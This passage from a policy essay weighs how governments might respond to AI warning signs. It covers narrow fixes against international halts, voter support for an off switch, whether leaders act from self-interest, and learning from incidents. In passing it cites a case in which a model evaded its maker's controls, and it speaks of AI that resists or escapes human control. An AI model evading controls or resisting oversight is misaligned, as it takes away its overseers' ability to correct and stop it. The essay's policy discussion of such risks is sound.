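However, governments moved quickly once a second event revived an issue people had already worked on. NASA made its commitment two months after the false alarm over 1997 XF11, and Congress passed the first bird-flu funding law four months after Hurricane Katrina. The Bletchley declaration came less than a year after ChatGPT. Much of the delay in the table came from developing proposals and finding allies, and people have been doing that work on AI for years. If that work is far enough along, the next strong signal could lead to a response within months.

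That would be fast enough to replace encryption or fund more testing, though perhaps not to control a model whose maker is already using it to build the next one. Companies could gain more time by slowing down, but one company acting alone cannot gain much, judging by the forecast for Anthropic's six-week delay.

### Patches, off switches and halts

Narrow remedies, such as repairing software or installing new encryption, are popular because each organisation can adopt them alone and benefits directly. But they leave the source of the danger in place. The next model may find flaws that the last one missed, and software repairs do nothing about biological weapons or an AI that resists control.

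A halt to the most advanced development would cover dangers that nobody has identified yet, but it is much harder to achieve. Each country and company would have to trust that its rivals had stopped too. Supporters have already drafted the full text of an international agreement that would delay superintelligence until developers know how to build it safely. They admit it would be costly for industry and financial markets. AI companies have no substitute to sell, unlike DuPont, which could accept limits on CFCs because it expected to sell the replacements.

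Public support for a ban on more powerful AI depends on the alternative. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June poll of 1,007 likely American voters, 63% preferred a ban to no regulation, but only 21% chose it over a milder measure. The most popular idea was a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, which 86% wanted.

An off switch could be a useful compromise. Governments would build the ability to stop dangerous AI work now and decide later whether to use it. For example, they could find out where the largest computers are and give someone the legal power to shut them down. This would shorten the delay after a warning. However, voters who support an off switch may be imagining a button on one machine, and an international system for shutting down data centres would be a much bigger project.

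A narrow remedy can make a broad one less likely if people feel they have dealt with the problem. It can also create habits and institutions that help later, as the first limits on CFCs did. Which effect wins out probably depends on who has a proposal ready. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that the United States invaded Iraq after the attacks of 11 September 2001 because some officials already wanted to, even though Iraq had little to do with the attacks. A prepared group might similarly use a small AI accident to secure a ban on superintelligence. The Iraq example also shows that a ready remedy can be a very poor fit for the event people use to justify it.

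### Would leaders act to save themselves?

Some people think governments don't need a disaster, or even a dramatic demonstration, to prepare for AI, because it threatens those in power as well as everybody else. A president can survive a flood or a financial crisis that ruins other people, but an AI that escaped human control could kill or overthrow the president too. They argue that leaders don't yet pay enough attention to this danger or understand it, that campaigners can change this before anyone dies, and that leaders will then treat AI as seriously as a possible war.

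Supporters of this view compare AI to nuclear weapons. Governments understood how destructive an atomic bomb would be before anyone had exploded one, and after the Second World War both the United States and the Soviet Union said they wanted nuclear disarmament. But the governments that understood the bomb early also built it, and they never agreed on how to get rid of it. Leaders who think AI will decide who holds power similarly have as much reason to want it before their rivals do as to fear it.

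The argument therefore depends on whether leaders believe superintelligence can be controlled. Self-interest favours a race if they think whoever builds it will control it, but favours an agreement to stop if they think nobody could, although each side would still worry about cheating. A demonstration of power alone, such as a famous proof, supports the belief that the builder will have control. Incidents like the one involving Hugging Face, in which a model evaded its maker's controls, are better evidence that nobody would, and so are more useful to advocates of restraint.

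Others doubt that leaders will reason their way to either belief, because people usually change their minds about such things after an emotional experience. Reagan's reaction to *WarGames* suggests that fiction can sometimes provide that experience without a real disaster, at least for someone already worried.

### Waiting for the cavalry

The campaigner who imagined the hospital disaster compares AI safety advocates who count on a warning shot to soldiers waiting for cavalry to rescue them. In the campaigner's view, hoping for people to die is callous and gives advocates an excuse to put off the slow work of persuasion. The campaigner also thinks an event works as a warning only for people who already know what it would mean, can recognise it quickly and can see what to do next. ChatGPT was such a warning for the campaigner, who knew enough linguistics to be shocked that a computer could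 talk so well and soon left another career to campaign for a pause.

Defenders of the idea reply that they hope for windows of opportunity, not disasters, and that expecting such windows should change what advocates do. Advocates would keep detailed proposals ready, get to know officials early and protect their credibility until it matters most, much as Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs do. Both sides want the preparation done first, so they disagree less than they seem to. They still have to decide how much effort to put into persuading the public now and how much to save for an opportunity that may never come.

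Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) is more pessimistic about acting early, arguing that lasting systems of governance seldom come from foresight alone and more often follow a failure. It cites Chernobyl, the 2007–2008 financial crisis and the 2017 WannaCry cyberattacks. An AI crisis could likewise create a narrow opening for cooperation. Exceptions include the treaties on Antarctica and outer space, which governments negotiated before any major disaster. But those treaties mostly limited things that countries were not yet doing, while AI companies would have to give up a business they already have.

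A more modest approach is to use small incidents to prepare for a larger response. After each one, governments could practise sharing information, check who has the authority to act and draft a limited rule that they could extend later. This approach depends less on any single demonstration, because an incident that changes no law can still lead to a working contact list or a better reporting system.

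Aviation became safer in roughly this way, as investigators studied each crash in detail and manufacturers fixed the faults identified. If Anyone Builds It objects that AI is different. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers could trace the likely cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant pipe. When a model misbehaves, its developers usually retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong inside it. This seriously limits what they can learn about the model. But a government can still learn from the incident how long the company took to report it and whether anyone had the power to make the company stop.
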